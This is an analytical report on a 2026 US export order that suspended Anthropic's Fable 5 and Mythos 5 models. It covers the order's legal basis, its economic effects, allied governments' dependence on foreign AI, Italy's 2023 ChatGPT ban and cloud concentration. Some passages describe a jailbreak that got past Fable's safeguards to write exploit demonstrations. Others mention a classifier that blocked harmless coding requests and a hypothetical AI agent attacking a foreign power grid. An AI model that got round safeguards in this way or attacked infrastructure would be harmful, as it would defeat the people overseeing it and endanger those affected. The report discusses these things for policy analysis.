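Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention American users, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone.

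Vetted American firms in Glasswing probably lost Mythos 5 because they also employ foreigners. When Lutnick restored access for some of those firms on 26 June, he had to exempt their foreign staff explicitly.

A licensing rule thus worked as a shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop a system. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality, Americans might have kept their access, which would have made the disruption in the US much smaller. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) concluded that officials had hastily used a broad measure instead of a targeted one because they were struggling to keep up with the technology and because of personality differences with Anthropic. However, Anthropic had no targeted alternative ready to offer them that afternoon.

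### The legal basis

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* explains. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Lutnick relied on two provisions:

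- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers find the use of both provisions novel. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights or source code, but never the model itself. Commerce had also held for years that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, and its three advisory opinions to that effect were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. Lutnick had also used a provision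 tied to particular countries to impose a requirement covering every foreign person in the world. The lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Charlie Bullock, a research fellow at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled. The order was also hard to reconcile with an executive order President Trump had issued ten days earlier, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

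Commerce could issue the letter quickly partly because it did not need other departments' approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that letters of this kind, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). If Commerce had been required to consult them, they might have caught a mistake, but the models would probably also have kept running for days.

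### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The stated risk was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick did not set out the evidence. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave a more practical reason: the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Officials told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. They also complained that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report as an isolated finding instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

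Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. The department has not published that evaluation.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, the company wrote that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. It doubted that any provider could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe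 deployments, but it wanted that power set out in a statute, with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

Anthropic's later tests support its account of the Amazon report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate, because the researchers had asked the same things that ordinary defenders ask.

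These tests do not fully resolve the government's concern. Fable contains the same model as Mythos, so only its safeguards prevent the public from using Mythos-level capabilities. An official who hears that someone has bypassed one safeguard may reasonably wonder what else could be bypassed, even if the first demonstration is trivial. Anthropic replied that the technique only unlocked mostly harmless requests, which its classifiers block as a safety margin, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic, the government's own testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

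### Who lost what in the United States

Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people", which must mean the number who had access, since far fewer can have tried it in three days. Businesses adopted it quickly. Within four days of Fable's release, Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to many AI models, was sending it 22 requests for every 100 it sent to Opus 4.8 (Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026).

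Programmers probably noticed the loss first. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout its Copilot assistant on the same day, but kept Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models. Requests to Fable through the web-hosting company Netlify were still failing the next morning, according to the incident record in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify closed the incident after two days although Fable was still unavailable, so its length does not measure how long customers took to recover.

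Other firms handled the change for their customers. Cosmic, a content-management company, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every AI agent that used Fable to Opus 4.8, with no downtime. Cosmic is advertising its own reliability, but the claim is plausible because its customers had barely begun to use Fable. Companies in regulated industries may have had a harder time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to search for hidden connections to the two models, and to check whether their validation procedures and promises to customers required a review before they switched.

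Customers' contracts offered little help. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that 18 days is too long for the service credits that usually cover an outage and may be too short to justify ending a contract. The Commerce Department did not warn customers beforehand or give them a say in the decision.

Cyber defenders objected most loudly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that more than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June and more than 100 signed eventually, including security executives and researchers. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos said officials seemed alarmed that Fable could write a proof of concept, which demonstrates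 that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on one, but defenders need it to understand what they are fixing. The signatories also asked that future rules come from an open rule-making process and that enforcement give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems, Defense One (2026) reported.

They argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do the same thing, which implies that the order prevented little harm. But it also implies that defenders could have used those models and lost little, which is in some tension with their claim that the order hurt defenders. Both claims can be true if Fable was no better at the particular task in Amazon's report but better at security work in general. The loss of Mythos 5 is easier to understand, because Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete automated attack, and the defenders in Glasswing had access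 to them for that reason. Nobody seems to have published how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

The order also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. For a few days, Americans who wanted the newest models therefore had less choice than if the government had restricted only Anthropic.

### Measured effects

The best measurement comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which used the suspension as a natural experiment. Claude's coding tool can label work it helps produce with the model's name. Hua found 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable during the three days it was available and followed their pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project. She compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

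The switch was almost immediate. Of the first group's labelled pull requests, 82.3% named Fable while it was available and 0.9% did during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Hua found that the share of pull requests the project accepted, or merged, within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could well be zero. The developers did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests per day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

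Merging is a weak test of quality, however. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, typically within half an hour. Over 90% of the Fable users' pull requests were already being merged before Fable existed, so a better model had little room to raise that figure. Code written with Opus might have taken more effort or contained more faults without affecting the merge rate. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a serious interruption to programmers' work.

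Only 26.9% of the group's labelled pull requests named Fable in the two weeks after it came back. Opus might have proved good enough. But Anthropic also brought Fable back with a weekly usage cap, followed by separate charges, and a classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often, any of which could have discouraged people from using it.

Traffic data are harder to interpret. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used figures from OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7%. The post concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model, on 16 June, and it would surely have gained users anyway. Anthropic's share had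 been 19.1% in the week before Fable's release, so about half of the fall reversed the rise at launch. The post's totals also show Anthropic handling roughly a fifth more traffic in late June than before the launch. At Vercel, traffic across all providers grew by 29% in June despite the suspension.

A press article from later that summer, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, attributed a dip in Anthropic's own revenue growth in June largely to the order and said growth had since recovered.

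IsDown (2026) logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the substitute model, about an hour after the suspension notice. Displaced Fable users might have overloaded it, but the same log lists errors on Opus 4.8 on 8 June, the day before Fable's release, so the later errors could equally have been unrelated to the suspension. There are no published figures for failures at hospitals, utilities or banks, or for how long organisations took to recover. Such failures might have gone unreported, but many critics of the order were looking for examples, so a serious one would probably have come to light.

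### How the models came back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the first weekend calling officials, without success. Senior technical staff arrived in Washington on 14 June, but the talks had ended by 16 June with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, which most experts consider impossible. The talks resumed, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick while Amodei kept a lower profile. By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

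Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria he would use to restore access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for a reply by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The list included agencies, which suggests that the order had cut off parts of the government too. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026),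 and Fable stayed offline.

Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In his letter of 30 June, he cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose them if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no right to a hearing.

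Anthropic published more detailed commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It had also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that companies and governments could agree on which jailbreaks justify urgent action.

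### Why Commerce reversed the order

The official explanation is that Anthropic dealt with the danger. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, and that the final letter rested on a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. The new classifier did block the technique that had started the dispute. But Commerce never explained which change satisfied it, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted when the restrictions were lifted. Foreign users also got Fable back without a nationality check. If their access was the main danger on 12 June, the classifier and the promises must have reduced that danger a great deal in 18 days. Anthropic's position was that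 the technique had never been dangerous, in which case blocking it hardly changed the risk.

The commitments may therefore have mattered more than the classifier, and the order may have worked as leverage whether or not it improved security. Commerce gained early access to future models and a promise of cooperation from a company that officials had accused of not taking them seriously. Anthropic had strong reasons to agree. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests investors would worry that the government could turn off the company's products at will.

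Lobbying is hard to separate from these negotiations, since the people asking for the models back were also offering changes. The public campaign seems to have had little immediate effect, because the talks reached an impasse two days after the defenders' letter appeared. It may have helped later. The first concession came on the House members' deadline for answers, though that could be a coincidence. The lawsuit and the weak legal basis also gave Commerce a reason to settle before a judge examined its legal theory.

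Disruption may have been one reason for lifting the order, and the sequence in which access returned offers some support for this. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable and was more dangerous in the wrong hands, yet it came back first, to defenders and infrastructure operators, who presumably needed it most. The government had also vetted these organisations, so trust explains the sequence about as well as need does. Officials did not publicly give disruption as a reason for lifting the order. Commerce may have intended a short suspension from the start, since the official who spoke to Axios on the first day expected the government to harden its systems within a few weeks.

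The new safeguards and Anthropic's commitments probably explain the reversal, and outside pressure probably affected its speed. Disruption seems to have been a minor cause, since critical users waited two weeks for exemptions. If the disruption had been unbearable, they would probably have received exemptions within days.

### What the case can show about dependence

The June order is strong evidence that a concentrated industry is easy to stop. One letter to one company removed a frontier model from the whole market in an evening. Commerce's legal authority was doubtful, but Anthropic complied rather than risk criminal penalties to test whether the order was valid. The speed depended on Anthropic keeping the weights private and running the models itself or through a few cloud companies. A letter to Z.ai would not have removed the copies of GLM-5.2 that other people had already downloaded.

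But the order also cost little, so the threshold for stopping, c × T / L, was very low. If losing Fable cost its users $50 million a day, they needed one day to switch, and a disaster would cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would also give a low threshold for a three-day-old model with a close substitute. The officials who acted within about a day of Jassy's call therefore had little cost to weigh against stopping.

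Anthropic argued that Haiku, GPT-5.5 and Kimi shared the skill the government considered dangerous. If that skill was the danger, a consistent government would have had to stop those models too, and users would have had nothing comparable to switch to. Whether or not the Commerce Department was right to treat Mythos-class models as uniquely dangerous, doing so left every user with an alternative.

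For most of these customers, the alternative was another Anthropic model. GitHub kept Opus 4.8 running, Cosmic moved its agents to it, and three quarters of the labelled work in Hua's study went there. The switch was easy because customers could keep the same supplier and software, but it also meant that few of them tested a fallback that would have worked under an order against Anthropic as a whole. If the letter had also covered Opus 4.8, they would all have had to turn to rival companies that same evening, some without a contract in place.

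## Countries that rely on foreign models

The June order targeted foreigners, and allied governments could do little except ask to regain access to the two models. Countries that rely on foreign models have two weaknesses that are easy to confuse. A foreign government or company can cut them off from a model they use, and they may be unable to make a foreign provider stop.

Only the inability to stop a provider directly deprives a country of the power to pause AI. How serious this is depends on where the danger lies. If people or agencies inside the country are using a model harmfully, the state can forbid that use, order the provider not to offer the model there, or tell app stores and internet companies to block it. The model itself would still run on servers abroad. If an AI agent running in a Virginia data centre were attacking the Danish power grid, Denmark could disconnect the systems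 under attack, but it would need the provider or the American authorities to switch the agent off. A country without a frontier developer also has no training to pause, so it can only try to persuade countries with frontier developers to pause theirs.

The risk of being cut off can still discourage a state from using its powers. A regulator that orders a provider to withdraw one model may fear that the provider will withdraw its other products too, or that the provider's home government will retaliate. That expected loss adds to the cost of stopping, so the threshold becomes (c × T + r × R) / L, where r is the probability of retaliation and R is its cost. In the first invented example, where the interruption cost $1 billion and the potential harm was valued at $50 billion, the threshold was 2%. A 20% chance of retaliation costing $20 billion raises it to 10%. No government seems to have admitted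 to holding back for this reason, though such a decision would be hard to detect.

### Where the computing power and the models are

The United States and China together control roughly nine tenths of the world's capacity for training and running frontier models and produced every model in the top fifty, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) bases its argument about what other countries can do on these figures.

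Woodward and Rogoyski argue that cyber defenders increasingly need capable AI models, because attackers can get them by abusing ordinary commercial accounts or downloading open-weight models. But the June order showed that a state which hosts the providers can withdraw their models by administrative letter, without notice and usually without compensation. It can also restore access selectively, which lets it ask for something in return. A dependent country could therefore lose the best models for defence while its attackers keep nearly equivalent ones. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no country can build its own frontier model, so they recommend a mixture of cheaper measures: agreements with the producing states, domestic computers to run open-weight models, and ordinary network security.

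They concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so losing access to a frontier model would not do great harm yet. They also consider the objection that export controls on software leak, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls which eventually fail can still shut a country out for months or years while the technology is advancing quickly. That seems right, although it is less persuasive for a country that can run a good open-weight model in the meantime.

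The paper is mostly about dependent states being cut off, but its figures also bear on how such a state could stop a foreign model, which it discusses much less. If two governments have authority over nine tenths of the relevant machines, a worldwide halt needs the agreement of very few parties. This supports the view that a concentrated industry is easier to stop, but it also means that those two governments, and not the other countries, would make the decision.

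### What allies lost in June 2026

Allied governments had only just obtained much of the access they lost. The EU negotiated for weeks over Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic had added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders. The South Korean members included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the national internet security agency. According to Shin's *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (2026), they had received login details but had not started using the model. They lost the chance to find flaws in their software with Mythos, but none of their existing work depended on it.

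Japan's government and some of its banks joined Glasswing on the same day, under an arrangement with the US Treasury that the finance minister described in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). On 24 June, with Mythos still suspended, she announced that Google would give Japan's three largest banks access to CodeMender, which finds and repairs software flaws. OpenAI was already supplying them, according to the transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency. The banks therefore had two possible substitutes within 12 days of the order. Both were American, and on 26 June OpenAI restricted its newest model at the US government's request. The substitutes protected Japan against the loss of one provider, but would not have helped if the US government had restricted all the providers.

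Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The first institutions to regain access to Mythos, on 26 June, were all American.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work "stopped mid-task". Some probably did, but the models were three days old, and the developers in Hua's study switched almost immediately. No one has published figures for losses in particular countries.

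The allies publicly objected more to discrimination than to the stop itself. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they did not now diversify: "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, called the order a "kill switch" (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

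The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". At dinner on the first evening, representatives of several countries raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme, under which allied countries or companies could use the most advanced American models. The talks were exploratory and settled nothing, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

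President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that Washington had recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist". According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), he warned that American AI firms could lose value if they suddenly switched off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The summit produced plans for a platform where democracies would define standards, and for a ministerial meeting in September. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU avoided a public row and pressed for closer cooperation.

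The allies mostly asked for their access to be restored. None of the proposals reported from Evian would have given them a way to make an American provider stop, perhaps because their problem that week was a lack of access.

Even testing foreign models requires permission. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, saying that the United States should check its own companies' systems first. The request was not an order, but the companies did not object, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cited Politico. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House reversed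 its position by 11 October (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Two days later, the administration still had not published its framework for approving models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed as an open question whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments.

These few weeks bear more directly on the power to pause than the loss of Mythos in June does. A government that cannot test a model has a poor idea of p, the probability that the danger is real, so it might leave a dangerous model running or ban a harmless one.

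### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy showed early on that a country can make a foreign provider stop offering a model to its residents. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train ChatGPT, and objected that nothing kept young children from using the service. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It blocked users in Italy from about 1 April.

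On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. It met enough of these conditions to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began. The model kept running outside Italy throughout. The regulator had the legal authority to order the block, and OpenAI had the technical means to carry it out. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people in Italy could have depended on it for essential work.

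In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden announcement of Italy's ban to measure how losing ChatGPT affected programmers. They collected the public activity of 1,786 GitHub users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. They compared how each group's activity changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it. The difference between the two changes would be the effect of the ban if nothing else had affected Italy differently.

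The main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release roughly halved, falling by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling it a 50% fall in output. Total activity, code changes and a broader measure of output did not change significantly for these users, and none of the four measures did for users without a listed organisation. Only one of the eight comparisons was significant, so the fall in releases could be chance. Even if it is real, programmers may simply have published a few releases two days late.

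The evidence that people got round the block is stronger. Many looked for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On a scale where 100 is a country's peak, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries on the first working day, and 21 points above it on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where a user is connecting from, rose by roughly 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers lost time finding a way round the ban and then carried on as before.

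Their follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), is the larger study described earlier. It notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban. Programmers who wanted AI help could switch to Copilot or use a VPN, so neither paper measured the effect of losing AI entirely. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also uses a ChatGPT ban to study software developers, limits one of its analyses to the first week because people who evade a ban make its effect look smaller than it is.

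How much these leaks matter depends on the purpose of the pause. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data, and a few determined users with VPNs did not prevent that. A national block would be less effective against criminals using a model to write attack code, because they are the users most likely to evade it.

### DeepSeek and later blocks

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. When the regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and on 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator had little leverage because DeepSeek had no business in Italy to protect comparable to that of OpenAI, which had negotiated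 its return within a month because it wanted European customers.

South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek but stopped less of its use. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there from 15 February 2025, after the privacy regulator raised concerns about where users' data went. People who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after the company changed its privacy terms. Australia and Taiwan took the narrower measure of banning DeepSeek from government devices.

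None of these steps could stop people from using DeepSeek's R1 model, because the company had published its weights on 20 January. Anyone in Italy or South Korea could still download the model or use a copy hosted by an American company. Blocking the chatbot may have been enough if the worry was personal data going to China, but it could not have kept people from using a dangerous ability in the model itself.

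Later blocks have mostly concerned a government's own use. On 26 October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices, which house its ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff computers, as Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) and InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) reported. The Offices' digital director cited the security risk of using services whose developers had no agreement with the Offices. Some staff kept access to both through an internal platform called Intric, and everyone could use Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft has relied on OpenAI's models and built Claude into some of its products, so the Swedish government may have changed how its staff reach these models more than which models they use. The block caused little disruption because the approved services were already in place.

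Nobody seems to have measured the effects of the DeepSeek or Swedish blocks, or of any later national suspension, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did for Italy. The best data on a government-ordered pause in the use of a foreign model are therefore more than three years old, from a time when far fewer people relied on language models.

### National models, local copies and guarantees

Most of the proposed remedies help a state cope with losing a foreign AI service. They help it stop such a service mainly by shortening T, the time until a replacement works. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's order-of-magnitude estimates.

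| Remedy | Helps to stop a foreign service? | Helps to survive losing one? | Cost | Capability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier model | Indirectly, as a replacement | Yes, if it keeps up | Billions of dollars, rising each year | No country outside the US and China is close |
| Open-weight model run at home | Indirectly, as a replacement | Yes | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months behind the best closed models |
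| Open-weight model adapted to a national language | Slightly | For some tasks | Under $10 million per model, plus machines | Limited by the model it starts from |
| Contracts and government guarantees | Only if they include a right to demand a stop | They buy time to switch | Little money, possibly political concessions | No gap while access lasts |

A national frontier model would give a state the most control, because the state could stop the model or keep it running without anyone's permission. But the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. All of them together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI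 supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Money alone does not remove the dependence. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, but it still needs American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China. In its June 2026 strategy, Canada acknowledges that "Government operations rely on infrastructure Canada does not own", according to Newsday (2026). Canada plans to build a public supercomputer and form a coalition of democracies that would pool their computing power. Pooling may be the only realistic way for middle-sized countries to try to reduce their dependence.

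Staying about a year behind the leading models costs a country much less than matching them. About every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so a determined state can build something like last year's model. That would be enough for much government work, such as sorting documents or reviewing code.

Most states can end their dependence on foreign providers sooner by downloading an open-weight model than by building their own. They can run it on machines they control, where neither the developer nor its government can shut it off. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 2026).

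The gap was wider on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Moonshot released a much stronger successor in October, and the closed models have also improved since July.

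A government also needs chips to run such a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3, and serving a whole civil service would take many times that. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a website or hosting company, since in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The chips would still be imported, but once delivered they are harder to withdraw than an online service.

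Local copies of models make a pause easier in some ways and harder in others. A ministry with a tested copy can stop using Claude or ChatGPT within hours, so T falls, and it can shut down its own copy at any time. But if a danger were common to all comparable models, the government would also have to shut down its fallback and every private copy in the country. A state that encourages its banks and hospitals to run their own models becomes harder to coerce from abroad, but its regulators have more machines to find in an emergency.

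Contracts are the cheapest remedy, but they are easy to overrate. A customer can ask a provider for notice before it withdraws a model and for help with the transition, but no provider can promise to disobey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate with each other for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They acknowledge that such promises have limits. European countries built Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could always deny them GPS.

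These agreements, as described, would protect a country's supply of AI. A state that also wanted to be able to stop a foreign model would need different terms: a named contact at the provider who can act at any hour, a duty for the provider to suspend service to the country on request, and a promise from the provider's home government to act against a system that is causing harm abroad. That promise would matter most in the case of the agent in Virginia, but it is also the hardest to get, because a government would have to interrupt its own companies' operations based on another government's evidence.

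A state can do more on its own networks. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving AI agents narrow permissions that the organisation can revoke, separating networks, and monitoring closely enough to notice when an agent is out of control. A ministry that has done this can shut out a foreign agent without asking anyone abroad, though staff still need another way to finish the agent's work.

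## Cloud concentration and what past outages show

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computers that run their models from cloud companies, which own large data centres and sell computing power. If a bank keeps a second AI provider as a fallback, both providers may rent from the same cloud company, and a single outage there could disable both models. Outages are also the closest thing to a rehearsal for a pause in the use of AI, because they show what stops working when a widely shared service disappears and how long recovery takes.

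### Who runs the data centres

The market-analysis firm Synergy Research Group estimates that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and that 61% of it went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). The last column of the table shows which frontier developers rely on each company. It combines *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, with contracts listed by the investors' newsletter AIStockWire (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026).

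| Cloud company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Frontier developers that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | Anthropic (a main supplier), OpenAI |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | OpenAI (a main supplier), Anthropic |
| Google | 13% | 16% | Anthropic (a main supplier), Google itself |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | OpenAI (a main supplier) |

The three leaders held a combined 62% a year earlier, so the market as a whole is not getting more concentrated, but ownership of AI chips is. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

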